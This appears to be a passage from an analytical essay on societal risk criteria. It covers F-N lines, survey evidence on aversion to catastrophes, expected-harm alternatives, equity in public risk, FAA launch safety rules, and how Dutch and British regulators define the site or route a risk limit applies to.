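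People who work on safety do not clearly think differently. Abrahamsson and Tehler (2006), in *Risk preferences regarding multiple fatalities and some implications for societal risk*, studied 87 people in Sweden with professional or educational knowledge of risk and crisis management. Each person compared pairs of gambles with different death tolls and stated the number of deaths that would make the two equally bad. Each answer was used in the next pair, and the researchers worked out from the full sequence how bad the person considered any toll from 0 to 1,000 deaths. For most of them, each further death made the outcome worse by less than the one before. They would therefore rather risk a large accident than accept the same expected number of deaths for certain.

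In a Swedish traffic-safety survey from 2012, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with single deaths. Public administrators were split, with about 40% on each side and 20% indifferent. But a 1991 study of 22 senior French administrators found strong aversion to large accidents. Rheinberger and Treich advise caution about this result because the participants were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind.

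Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, criticised government agencies for giving large accidents extra weight without evidence that the public wants it. In one experiment, people chose between road-safety options that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people died. If the badness of an accident with n deaths is nˣ, their choices implied an exponent x of 0.84, which would make an accident with 100 deaths about 7 times as bad as one with 10. If badness were proportional to deaths, the larger accident would be 10 times as bad, and the Dutch line requires it to be 100 times rarer. However, the options involved only 1 to 6 deaths a year, so the exponent may not hold for a disaster.

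Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from 1981 to 2012. Thirteen show a preference for rare large accidents over more frequent small ones, three show the opposite, and three are mixed. Some of the thirteen are weak evidence, though. In one experiment, 53 participants had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or give half the islanders a 5% risk and the other half 15%. All but one chose equal risks. Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe because equal risks make the death toll more variable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal risks and 2.96 with unequal ones, so the participants were almost certainly thinking about fairness.

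The answers also depend on wording. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. One would save exactly 200 of them, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. When they described the same results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. A later version mentioned both deaths and lives saved, and 43% chose the certain outcome.

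One of the three results that showed aversion failed to replicate. In 1982, 100 of 118 people approved of sacrificing one unnamed person to save 99 others rather than exposing all 100 to a 1% risk of death. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred the shared risk.

Another of the three came from a 2006 study of nuclear accidents with 4,000 to 20,000 deaths. Participants focused on how many people an accident would kill and paid little attention to its probability. Most of the other studies involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk. The evidence against aversion is therefore strongest for accidents the size of a train crash and much weaker for the largest disasters. The evidence may also depend on how much people dread the accident, since road accidents are familiar and drivers have some control over them.

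All these studies used hypothetical questions, and few people have made safety policy for a whole society. Even so, the studies give little support to the claim that a slope of 2 reflects what the public wants.

### What a regulator should weigh

A regulator should not simply adopt these preferences. Some participants may have cared less about each additional death because they could not take in large numbers, an effect psychologists call "psychophysical numbing". A regulator who values every life equally has no reason to give the hundredth death less weight than the first. Participants in Rheinberger's study said that the authorities should be held accountable for repeated small accidents, but regarded a rare large one as a random event. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't make the large accident less harmful.

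The surveys also provide little information about the wider effects of a disaster, because respondents had to compare death tolls in isolation and usually to ignore the cost of their decisions. Someone could reasonably say that 30 separate deaths on the Underground are as bad as 30 together, and still agree that the single accident would overwhelm hospitals or close the network for a month. A regulator has to include those consequences even if respondents don't think of them.

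Welfare theory also gives no general reason to give large accidents extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich consider two people whose lives depend on a coin toss. In one case, both live on heads and both die on tails. In the other, exactly one of them dies, and the coin decides which. Each person has a one-half chance of dying in both cases, and so the same expected welfare. A utilitarian who adds up expected welfare is therefore indifferent between the two cases, and so is someone who gives priority to the people with the worst prospects.

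A regulator who prefers the second case must care about the combined result of each toss. Many scholars find the methods that do this troubling, because the welfare of people whom a policy does not affect can then change how that policy is judged. Caring about combined results may also favor the first case, because a regulator who dislikes unequal outcomes would prefer that the two people share the same fate, even though the accident is larger.

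The best argument for extra weight is therefore the harm that a large accident does to people other than its victims. That harm would have to be very large to justify a slope of 2. The Dutch line requires an accident with 100 deaths to be 100 times rarer than one with 10, so the two risks are equally serious only if the larger accident does 100 times as much harm. If the smaller one harms only its 10 victims, the larger one must be as bad as 1,000 deaths, which means its harm to other people must equal 900 deaths. By the same reasoning, an accident with 1,000 deaths would have to be as bad as 100,000 deaths.

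Harm on that scale is plausible if an accident destroys a city's ability to function, but much less so for an explosion that kills 100 people in a wealthy country. Jongejan calls estimating the effect of large accidents on social life "hugely complicated", so a regulator may have to rely on judgement, but it could state that judgement openly. If it thought the wider harm from an accident with 100 deaths was as bad as 50 more deaths, it could count the accident as 150 deaths and use a line with a slope of 1, as HSE did in its 2012 guidance.

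## The case for judging total expected harm instead

A regulator that has decided how bad an accident with n deaths is may not need a criterion line at all. It could multiply the harm of each possible accident by its frequency, add up the results and compare the total with a limit. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued for an approach of this kind. They objected that criterion lines can give unreasonable conclusions and are inconsistent, and preferred a rule from statistical decision theory: minimise the expected "disutility", or average harm, from accidents. For a list of scenarios with frequencies fᵢ and deaths Nᵢ, that is

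D = Σᵢ fᵢ · u(Nᵢ)

where u(n) is the harm of an accident with n deaths. If u(n) = n, D is simply the expected number of deaths. A regulator who thinks large accidents are disproportionately bad can choose a u(n) that rises faster. If it counts an accident with 100 deaths as 150, the 150 goes into the sum. The proposal therefore leaves room for a special concern about disasters, but the regulator has to say how much worse they are, and has to count every accident.

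### The largest ratio

Evans and Verlander turned the comparison of an F-N curve with a criterion line C(n) into a single number:

v = the largest value of F(n)/C(n) over all n

A site passes if v is 1 or less. If v is 3, the line would have to be three times higher for the site to pass. Choosing between sites by v means comparing only the worst point on each curve, which decision theorists call a minimax rule. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates the objection that such a rule ignores other features of the risk that matter to the decision.

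They regard inconsistency as the more serious fault. If two systems are each just tolerable, treating them as one system and adding their allowances should make the combination just tolerable too, since nothing physical has changed. Expected harm always meets this condition because both the harms and the limits add up. Criterion lines can fail it, as they show with the line 1/n and two systems. One system has 0.1 accidents a year with 10 deaths each, and the other has 0.01 accidents a year with 100 deaths each. Each system just reaches its own line, but the pair falls well below its combined line of 2/n.

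| | F(n)/C(n) at 10 deaths | F(n)/C(n) at 100 deaths | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 accidents a year, 10 deaths each | 0.1/0.1 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 accidents a year, 100 deaths each | 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 | 0.01/0.01 = 1 | 1 |
| Both, against the doubled line | 0.11/0.2 = 0.55 | 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 | 0.55 |

Each system is exactly at its limit, but together they appear to have almost half of their allowance to spare, because the two curves touch the line at different places. Combining the systems averages the two ratios at each number of deaths, so the highest ratio for each system is offset by a lower one for the other. Expected deaths add correctly, with 1 a year for each system and 2 for the pair.

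The fault can change whether systems pass, as well as their scores. If both accidents were 50% more frequent, each system would fail with v = 1.5, but the pair would pass with 0.825. A company with two failing plants could then comply by having them assessed as one. Combining two passing systems cannot make them fail, because two curves that are below their own lines must add up to less than the sum of those lines. The result also depends on whether a line should grow with the number of sites, since the original pair would score 1.1 and fail without the doubled allowance.

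### A pass with seven times the deaths

The other objection, that criterion lines lead to unreasonable verdicts, is easiest to see with the line 0.01/n, applied up to 1,000 deaths. Suppose a plant's F-N curve lies exactly along it. The plant has a fatal accident once in 100 years on average, and half of these kill one person. An accident with 1,000 deaths happens once in 100,000 years. The plant passes, and its expected deaths are

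0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075 a year

Another plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills 1,000 people and has a frequency of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The line allows 10⁻⁵, so this plant fails by 10%. Its expected deaths are 0.011 a year, about a seventh of the total for the plant that passes. *F-N Criterion lines*, a set of slides by Høj on the same criticism, similarly compares two curves that both just meet the line. One has 0.01 expected deaths and the other 0.075, so two "equally acceptable" systems differ in risk by a factor of 7.5.

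This verdict isn't justified even though the line is meant to be stricter about large accidents, because the plant that passes has accidents with 1,000 deaths almost as often as the one that fails, and has all the smaller accidents as well. If the harm of an accident with n deaths is n², the weighting that corresponds to a slope of 2, the totals are 19.9 for the plant that passes and 11 for the one that fails. The order reverses only if harm rises faster than about n¹¹, which would make an accident with 100 deaths roughly a hundred billion times as bad as one with 10.

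Høj also works out the harm that steep lines imply in money. At 7 million Swiss francs per death, a slope of 2 implies that an accident with 100 deaths does about 69 billion francs of harm beyond the deaths themselves, and one with 1,000 deaths almost 7 trillion. With a slope of 3, the figure for 1,000 deaths rises to 7,000 trillion, while the whole world's yearly output is less than 100 trillion. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents and including them in the calculation, which seems right. A slope is a poor way to record such a judgement, because few people who look at a line on logarithmic axes will notice that it implies trillions of francs of harm.

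### Boundaries and rankings

One reply is that a limit only has to mark a boundary, not rank the sites on either side of it, so it does not matter that v would rank them badly. Road authorities limit the load on each axle of a lorry as well as the total weight, so a light lorry with one overloaded axle can break the rules while a heavier one complies. The axle limit is still reasonable, because a single overloaded axle can damage the road. Similarly, a regulator could hold that no site should have an accident with 1,000 deaths more often than once in 100,000 years, whatever the site's other risks.

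This reply works best in Britain, where the ALARP duty still applies below HSE's upper limit and its cost test uses expected deaths. At £1 million per death and a cost of up to ten times the benefit, the plant with 0.075 expected deaths a year could have to spend almost £19 million over 25 years to remove its risk. For the plant with 0.011 expected deaths a year, the figure would be less than £3 million. The duty can therefore require more spending from the plant with more expected deaths, even though that plant meets the line. In the Netherlands, the line worked more like a pass mark, so there was less chance of a later test correcting a bad result.

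But calling the line a boundary still leaves it open to the charge of inconsistency, because two plants can fail when assessed separately and pass when assessed together. A regulator can reduce the problem by defining in advance what counts as one site, as HSE did when it limited its criterion to a single major industrial activity. The result then depends partly on that definition, which has little to do with how dangerous the plants are.

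In *Seven Myths of Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2000) raises a different difficulty, which applies to expected harm itself. He rejects the idea that the severity of a risk is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. People take risks, run them or impose them on others, and it makes a big difference whether someone hoping to earn a fortune risks their own life or somebody else's. Hansson also rejects weighing total risks against total benefits, because the neighbours of a polluting factory bear all of its health risk but get a much smaller share of the gains.

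Hansson points out that economists usually refuse to let one person's gain cancel another's loss. A rich man can object if the state proposes to transfer his money to a poor woman, yet standard risk analysis lets others put her in danger against her will if he gains enough from it. Hansson would start instead from each person's right not to be exposed to risk by others, which other considerations can override only in exceptional cases or in that person's own interest. Whoever imposes a risk would then have to justify exposing this particular woman to it, as well as justifying the risk in general.

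This is a strong argument for keeping a limit on individual risk, but it doesn't support the criterion line. An F-N curve counts deaths without showing whose they are, so it no more reveals the neighbour's risk than an average does. The argument is also compatible with Evans and Verlander's proposal to replace the lines used for societal risk, because a regulator could do that and still cap each person's risk. Jongejan makes a similar distinction, relating societal-risk criteria to efficiency rather than equity. On that view, it is natural to judge societal risk by total harm and the cost of reducing it, and to leave fairness to the individual limit.

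### Keeney's conflict

A single function u(n) can't also account for fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* describes a case in which a small group bears the risk from a power plant while a different group benefits. In the companion paper, *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney proved that any utility function over the number of deaths that favours an even spread of risk must be "risk prone", which conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes.

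An example with two people is enough to show this. In the first arrangement, each person independently has a 0.1 chance of dying. In the second, one person has a 0.2 chance and the other has none.

| Number of deaths | Risks of 0.1 and 0.1 | Risks of 0.2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Expected deaths | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The equal arrangement is fairer, but both people could die under it. It replaces the unequal arrangement's 2% chance of one death with a 1% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of two. Someone who considers only the number of deaths and still prefers equal risks must therefore prefer a coin toss between no deaths and two deaths over one certain death, which is the opposite of what someone averse to catastrophes prefers.

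With risks p and q, and no harm if nobody dies, the expected harm is

(p + q) · u(1) + pq · [u(2) − 2u(1)]

For a fixed total p + q, the product pq is largest when the risks are equal. A function that favours equality must therefore make the bracket negative, so that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. Aversion to catastrophes makes it positive. With u(n) = n², the expected harm is 0.22 for equal risks and 0.20 for unequal ones, so a regulator using only that function would prefer to put all the risk on one person. If every death counts equally, the bracket is zero and the spread of risk does not affect expected harm. Keeney observes that neither the expected number of deaths nor the average risk per person promotes equity.

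At the risk levels regulators deal with, the effect is tiny. If two neighbours each have an independent risk of 10⁻⁶ a year, pq is 10⁻¹², which is too small to matter under any sensible u(n). So a regulator who tried to promote fairness by changing the curvature of u(n) would mostly fail. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) tested Keeney's choice in a survey. Most people preferred one certain death to a shared risk, but this result later failed to replicate.

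The conflict also depends on the deaths being independent, which they seldom are near a hazardous plant. Suppose a plant has two neighbours, and a gas cloud has a 0.1 chance of drifting east and killing one and a 0.1 chance of drifting west and killing the other. This arrangement is fair because the neighbours have equal risks, and they never die together. It would therefore satisfy both an individual limit of 0.1 and a complete ban on accidents with two deaths. Yet its chances of zero, one and two deaths are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the same as when one neighbour bears all the risk, so any measure based only on the number of deaths would rate the two arrangements equally.

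Keeney's result supports using two measures. It gives weaker support for setting a fixed limit on each, because a regulator could instead trade one measure against the other. Limits also don't remove the hard choices. If the only options were the two in the table, and the regulator allowed nobody a risk above 0.1 and no more than a 0.005 chance of two deaths, it would have to reject both. A regulator using a utility function would choose one of them. If the operator of a chemical plant can move it or add a safety system, rejecting both may be the better outcome, because the operator then has to look for a third option.

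### Counting who dies

One possible solution is to let the utility function depend on who dies as well as how many. For two people there are four outcomes: neither dies, only the first dies, only the second dies, or both die. In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, Fishburn (1984) examined six fairness conditions on how a given total risk is spread over these outcomes, and worked out which of them a utility function can satisfy together.

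In the gas cloud example, a harm function cannot capture the unfairness even if it takes account of who died, because the unfairness lies in the chances people had beforehand. If the two deaths are equally bad, the expected harm is the same whether the cloud threatens both neighbours equally or only the first. If the function treats the first neighbour's death as worse, sharing the risk has lower expected harm than placing it all on the first neighbour, but placing it all on the second has lower expected harm still. The fair arrangement can never rank above both unfair ones, because its expected harm is an average of theirs and so cannot be lower than both.

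A function can include those chances if the analyst makes them one of its inputs. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish the fairness of the process that puts people at risk ("ex ante" equity) from that of the deaths that follow ("ex post" equity), and build a utility model that includes loss of life and both kinds of equity. Sarin (1985), in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, develops measures of the two kinds of equity and combines them with the number of deaths to rank options. Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, return to comparing whole distributions of deaths and ask which conditions on such comparisons are compatible.

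A model with these extra terms avoids Keeney's conflict, but it needs the same information as the two limits, namely each person's risk and the distribution of the death toll. It also needs a rule for trading one against the other, such as how many fewer expected deaths would justify making one neighbour's risk ten times greater than everyone else's. Evans and Verlander could fairly reply that a regulator with two limits also has such a rule but hasn't written it down. Still, officials may find it much easier to agree on a maximum for each measure than on how much weight to give fairness.

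### The American launch rules

One set of safety rules already combines a limit on total expected harm with an individual limit and a separate test for large accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, and since March 2026 all such licensing has come under a single regulation, Part 450, according to FAA (2026). eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, from the government's continuously updated online version of its regulations, set these requirements for each launch as of 13 August 2026:

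- The expected number of casualties among the public must not exceed 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000 launches.
- No member of the public may have a probability of becoming a casualty above 10⁻⁶.
- The operator must protect people in areas it does not control against a "high consequence event".

Casualties include serious injuries as well as deaths. The same limits apply to reentries. Looser limits apply to workers at neighbouring launch facilities, and a separate rule covers people in aircraft.

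The FAA's limit on expected casualties is close to what Evans and Verlander wanted. It counts every casualty equally, though the FAA caps the total rather than minimising it. The limit rules out some launches that an individual limit would allow. If 1,000 people each have a risk of 10⁻⁶, nobody is over the individual limit, but the expected casualties are 10⁻³, ten times the collective limit. Conversely, a launch that puts a single person at a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵ uses only half of the collective limit but exceeds the individual limit fiftyfold.

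Neither limit would stop a launch with a one in 10 million chance of crashing into a crowd and injuring 500 people. The expected casualties are 5 × 10⁻⁵, and each person's risk is 10⁻⁷. The third requirement addresses such cases. An operator can meet it by using flight abort, which typically means shutting down or destroying a rocket that goes off course. Or it can show that no reasonably foreseeable type of failure, in any significant period of flight, would cause more than 10⁻³ "conditional expected casualties". This is the average number of casualties if the failure happens, however unlikely that is. For the crash into the crowd, it is 500, which is half a million times the threshold.

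The threshold is very strict. If every type of failure stays below it, the expected casualties from failures in uncontrolled areas are at most 10⁻³ times the probability that the rocket fails, so they could exceed the collective limit of 10⁻⁴ only if the rocket failed on more than one flight in ten.

But conditional expected casualties are still an average, so they don't distinguish a rare large accident from a more likely small one. A failure with a one in 1,000 chance of injuring one person has the same figure as a failure with a one in a million chance of injuring 1,000 people. An F-N curve would show the difference. FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), an advisory circular, says such a curve may be a suitable alternative but warns that it can take much more work. As a benchmark, it uses 12,644 fatal accidents involving small aircraft, of which 117 killed people on the ground.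 An operator may satisfy the FAA by showing that the casualty curve for a failure of its rocket is at least ten times lower than the curve for ground deaths in those accidents.

A third way to comply is to demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough. The FAA again takes its standard from aviation. Small aircraft have a fatal accident on about 8 in a million flights, and each accident kills an average of about 0.01 people on the ground. Airliners have a fatal accident rate ten times lower but kill about one person on the ground per accident. The FAA joins these two points with a straight line on logarithmic axes to find the tolerable failure rate for a rocket. A vehicle that would do a hundred times more harm therefore has to be only ten times less likely to fail. This is like a criterion line with a slope of one half, which is gentler than HSE's and the opposite of what an aversion to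 catastrophes would suggest. Few operators could use this option soon. According to the circular, demonstrating the small-aircraft rate with 50% confidence would take about 87,000 flights without a failure.

The FAA has treated the test for large accidents as the most negotiable of the three. FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021), a set of workshop slides, explained that operators may propose other, equally safe methods for this conditional-casualty test, but not for most of the other safety criteria. In March 2026 a committee of industry and government members asked the FAA to go further. Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026) calls the test "challenging, if not unworkable" for vehicles returning from orbit, which pass over a lot of inhabited land. Blowing up such a vehicle would scatter debris, and making it more reliable would not help it pass, because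 the conditional figure excludes the chance of failure. The committee wanted operators to show only that the risk of an event with multiple casualties is "extremely remote".

That change would bring probability back into the test, which seems reasonable, but "extremely remote" is not a number. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee also suggested that the FAA consider raising the collective and individual limits, which date from standards that government launch ranges adopted more than 15 years ago. The FAA had suggested a yearly risk budget for the whole industry, but the committee's members did not agree on it. Expected casualties would at least suit such a budget, since the totals for separate launches can be added.

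The limits themselves have not changed. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* describes five proposals, announced in October 2026, to simplify Part 450. According to the department, one would give operators more flexibility in showing that an alternative is equally safe. The FAA published three more proposals on 9 November and is taking comments until 9 December. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, reports that a broader overhaul of licensing is due in 2027.

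*FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (Jspace News, 2026) describes three November proposals, all concerning high-consequence events. One covers vehicles that fall out of orbit naturally, without anyone controlling where they come down. Their operators could skip the conditional-casualty calculation if they showed that the vehicle would break into pieces too small to make a multiple-casualty event likely. The FAA argues that the pieces would spread over a huge area, so separate fragments would be unlikely to injure several people as long as the vehicle met the collective limit. In this case, the limit on total expected harm would partly replace the test for large accidents. Another proposal would let operators switch off flight abort for one phase of a flight and switch it back on later.

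The remaining proposal concerns rockets that do use flight abort. The rules limit conditional expected casualties to 0.01 when a rocket leaves its planned path, and some applicants have calculated this separately for flights that the safety system aborts and flights that stray outside the limits of a useful mission. Jspace News reports that the FAA would require a single average of the two for each type of failure. Suppose that, for one type of failure, the system aborts nine out of ten flights, with 0.001 expected casualties each, and the tenth strays, with 0.08. If the average is weighted by how often each outcome happens, it is 0.0089, and the rocket meets the limit. Calculated separately, the stray flights would be at eight times the limit.

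## Which site, road or region a limit should apply to

Regulators of hazardous sites, like the FAA, have to decide which risks to add together before they compare the total with a limit. A limit of "no more than once in 5,000 years" could apply to one storage tank, a company's whole site, a kilometre of road or the entire country, and this choice can matter more than the number.

### What counts as one activity

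HSE's 2001 criterion (50 or more deaths at most once in 5,000 years) applies to a "single major industrial activity", which HSE defines as one whose risk the analyst assesses as a whole. This can be a long-distance pipeline, a railway used for dangerous goods, or all the chemical units that one company runs at the same place or "within a site boundary".

The figure came from a larger unit, all the installations at Canvey Island, which belonged to several companies. If five companies in one town each had a site exactly at the limit, the town could expect such an accident once in 1,000 years. If all of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites were at the limit, the country could expect one every three or four years. Most sites are below the limit, but the criterion would allow them all to reach it.

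Before the 2024 reform, Dutch analysts calculated societal risk separately for each kilometre of a transport route or pipeline, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local authorities by Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a network of safety specialists. The reference value for each kilometre was 10⁻²/n², ten times the value for an entire chemical works.

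The Dutch value is usually stricter than HSE's criterion, but it can be looser on a long route because it applies to each kilometre rather than to the whole route. At 50 deaths, the Dutch value for an industrial site is 500 times stricter than HSE's criterion. For a railway, the Dutch value allows 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year on each kilometre, while HSE's criterion allows 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year on the whole line. The totals are equal on a 50 km line, and on a 300 km line the Dutch value would allow six times as much as HSE's.

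### A route that passes and a safer one that fails

Jongejan compares two roads, each 25 km long. On one, every kilometre is exactly at the reference value, so the road passes. On the other, one kilometre is at five times that value and the remaining 24 have little risk. This road fails, although its total risk is lower.

Suppose each of the 24 quiet kilometres is at a tenth of the reference value. The total for the road that fails is then 5 + 24 × 0.1 = 7.4 times the allowance for one kilometre, compared with 25 times for the road that passes. An accident with 10 or more deaths would happen about once in 1,350 years on the road that fails and once in 400 years on the road that passes. (The curves add up neatly because they all have the same shape. When the shapes differ, combining them can turn two failures into a pass, as Evans and Verlander showed.)

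A regulator could instead set one limit for the whole road, at 25 times the allowance for a kilometre. Both roads would pass, the safer one by a wider margin. But this limit would also let a single kilometre, perhaps one with a town on it, have 25 times its former allowance if the others had no risk. Larger units measure the national total better but make it harder to see where the danger is concentrated.

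The regulator also has to decide which cargoes and vehicles to include. The narrowest option Jongejan lists is one substance carried by one mode of transport, such as LPG by road, and the widest is every dangerous substance carried by every mode. Jongejan assumes the public worries most about all the dangerous goods carried by one mode, taken together. Applying the limit to that group would also give planners one line to check instead of one for each substance.

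Jongejan sees a problem with setting a limit for all the hazards in a region, because research on risk perception usually relates people's attitudes to kinds of hazard, not to places. That research may miss attitudes to places, since residents of Canvey Island and their MP objected to the whole collection of plants around them.

### The same line for every site

The simplest policy is to set the same limit for every site. Officials don't have to estimate what safety would cost each company, and no company can complain that a competitor has a looser limit. ODRU, the environmental agency that drafted the policy Stichtse Vecht published in 2026, argues similarly for common safety rules across the Utrecht region. All developers would face the same requirements, all residents would get the same protection, and advisers would not have to work with 15 different policies.

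Jongejan argues that setting uniform societal limits confuses efficiency with equity, which is a matter for the individual limit. A societal limit should balance the harm from large accidents against the cost of preventing them, and that cost varies from site to site.

Suppose two plants each have a 3 × 10⁻⁷ chance a year of an accident that kills 100 people. The government wants to reduce the combined frequency of these accidents from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Each reduction of 10⁻⁷ costs €1 million at the modern plant and €10 million at the old one. A uniform limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ would require one reduction at each plant, for €11 million. Making both reductions at the modern plant would achieve the same combined frequency for €2 million. The old plant's neighbours would then face three times the risk faced by the modern plant's neighbours, but still less than a third of the Dutch individual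 limit.

This argument is strong if only the national total matters, but weaker if a disaster also harms the community where it happens. A village that loses 100 people suffers in ways that no individual limit covers, so communities might have their own claim to equal protection. That claim would support a limit for each village or town, covering every hazard nearby, rather than a uniform limit for each company's site.

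### Sharing out a national budget

Jongejan would start with a limit for the whole country and divide it among sites and routes according to how much the next small reduction in risk would cost at each. Jongejan accepts that this is probably too complicated. The regulator would need cost estimates from companies, which would have a reason to exaggerate them. Jongejan therefore proposes a rough substitute, based on how much hazardous material each site or route handles.

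For road transport, Jongejan draws a national line of 1.5/n² a year, which just touches the estimated F-N curve for all dangerous goods on Dutch roads. To compare substances, Jongejan divides the yearly tonnage of each by its threshold in the Seveso Directive. The threshold is 200 tonnes for LPG and 25 tonnes for chlorine, so a tonne of chlorine counts as much as eight tonnes of LPG.

In an imaginary network of six routes, route 1 carries 250,000 tonnes of LPG and 5,000 tonnes of chlorine a year. Its score is 1,250 + 200 = 1,450, out of a network total of 4,075. Route 1 therefore receives 0.36 of the national risk budget of 1.5/n², so its limit is 0.54/n².

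| Route | LPG (thousand tonnes a year) | Chlorine (thousand tonnes a year) | Score | Share of budget | Limit for the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 5 | 1,450 | 0.36 | 0.54/n² |
| 2 | 190 | 5 | 1,150 | 0.28 | 0.42/n² |
| 3 | 170 | 0 | 850 | 0.21 | 0.315/n² |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 275 | 0.07 | 0.105/n² |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.075/n² |
| 6 | 30 | 0 | 150 | 0.04 | 0.06/n² |

Jongejan admits that the method "can hardly be called scientifically sound" and offers it mainly to stimulate debate. One problem is that routes with more dangerous traffic get looser limits. If route 1 stopped carrying chlorine, its share would fall to 0.32 and its limit would tighten to 0.48/n², while every other route's limit would loosen.

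The method also does not account for who lives beside the road. A route through a city and a route through farmland get the same limit if they carry the same cargo, although the cost of reducing risk probably differs greatly between them.

The scoring also ignores distance, so a route's share of the national budget depends on how officials divide it. If they split route 1 into two halves, each half would carry all of the route's traffic and score 1,450. Together the halves would receive 0.52 of the budget instead of 0.36, even though no lorry had changed its journey. Multiplying each score by the length of the route would fix this.

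The size of the budget is also questionable. The line touches the existing F-N curve, so using it as the limit assumes that the present level of risk is the right one. It also leaves little room for new traffic unless existing routes become safer. The national rule behind the Dutch line for industrial sites similarly relied on accident statistics.

Jongejan suggests simplifying the results into two classes of route, with limits of about 0.3/n² and 0.05/n², and then converting these into limits per kilometre. An analyst would then study only the kilometre beside a proposed building. That would be practical, but within each route it would bring back the anomaly of the two 25 km roads.

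The Netherlands already directs dangerous traffic through the Basisnet, a national network of main roads, railways and waterways on which the government guarantees the transport of dangerous goods within certain limits. ODRU reports that it is not working well. Some railway lines that should have little or no such traffic have too much, while others are far below their capacity. The infrastructure minister is responsible for the network, so municipalities that find the risk unacceptable can do little except lobby the government. A budget for each route would have the same weakness unless someone enforced it.

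### Splitting a plant or moving its risk

When a limit applies to each company, the owner of a plant that exceeds it has a reason to split the plant into separate companies. Suppose accidents that kill 100 people have a total frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year at one plant, twice the old Dutch reference value. If the owner split the plant into two companies with half the risk each, both would comply, although nothing on the site had changed.

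In the Netherlands, the individual limit used to prevent this. Jongejan explains that the two new companies would have counted as neighbours, so the risk they posed to each other's staff would almost certainly have been too high, and one would have had to close. The External Safety Decree of 2004 dropped the rule on neighbouring plants. In Britain, HSE's phrase "within a site boundary" might allow an inspector to treat two companies behind one fence as a single activity.

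An operator can also reduce the risk on its site by moving it elsewhere. HSE's *ALARP SPC 9* (2025), a guide for inspectors, gives the example of a company that stops storing a hazardous substance and has road tankers deliver it as needed. This makes the site safer but increases the risk along the road. Inspectors must weigh that added risk against the benefit, but only to the extent that the operator controls the added risk.

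Suppose the change cuts expected deaths around the site from 0.010 to 0.004 a year but adds 0.005 a year along the road. The net reduction is 0.001 deaths a year, but if another company runs the tankers and the operator has no control over them, the calculation could show a reduction of 0.006. The rule is fair to the operator, who can hardly be held responsible for another company's drivers. But somebody still has to add the two risks together, and a limit on the site alone does not require anyone to do so.

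The problem is smaller when the risk stays with the same employer. HSE describes a company that replaces a bulk store with drums. People outside the site are safer, but the workers who change the drums are in more danger. The employer controls both risks and must consider both.

### One neighbour and several sources

Individual limits have the same problem. If three businesses each expose a house to a risk of 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year, each is below the Dutch limit of 10⁻⁶, but the residents' total risk is 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. According to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, analysts working under the Environment and Planning Act calculate location-based risk for each activity or installation. They add up the risks from all of a company's installations only if it is a Seveso site. Three activities at a company that is not a Seveso site could therefore each meet the limit while together exceeding it.

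This is hard to reconcile with the argument from rights. If residents have a right to a certain level of protection, it should not matter to them who owns the tank that explodes.

In a 1980s policy document, the Dutch government proposed that nobody's total risk should exceed ten times the maximum for one source, according to *Cumulatie in risico- en veiligheidsvraagstukken*, a study for the infrastructure ministry by Kleinjans, Ale and à Campo (2016). With a limit of 10⁻⁶ a year for each source, the total could be at most 10⁻⁵ a year. Such a limit would also leave open which companies must make reductions when several together exceed it, and the regulator would again have to divide a risk budget among them.

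The debate continued for decades. In 1993 a group of Dutch research institutes began mapping places where people were exposed to more than one environmental hazard, and looked for links with local differences in health. They found the subject extremely complex. By 2016 cumulative risk still had no generally accepted definition, and Kleinjans and colleagues suggested giving it a central place in the coming Environment and Planning Act.

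Part of the difficulty is that the debate also covered noise, pesticides and air pollution, which are hard to combine in one figure. That is a poor reason not to add up the risks from neighbouring chemical plants, since they are all yearly probabilities of death.

Adding up the risks from neighbouring plants can give too low a total, because an explosion at one can cause an accident at another. Kleinjans and colleagues open their study with an analogous story, in which an elder tells an anthropologist that 2 + 2 = 5 because tying together two ropes that have two knots each creates a fifth knot. ODRU lists this "domino effect" between plants separately from cumulative risk.

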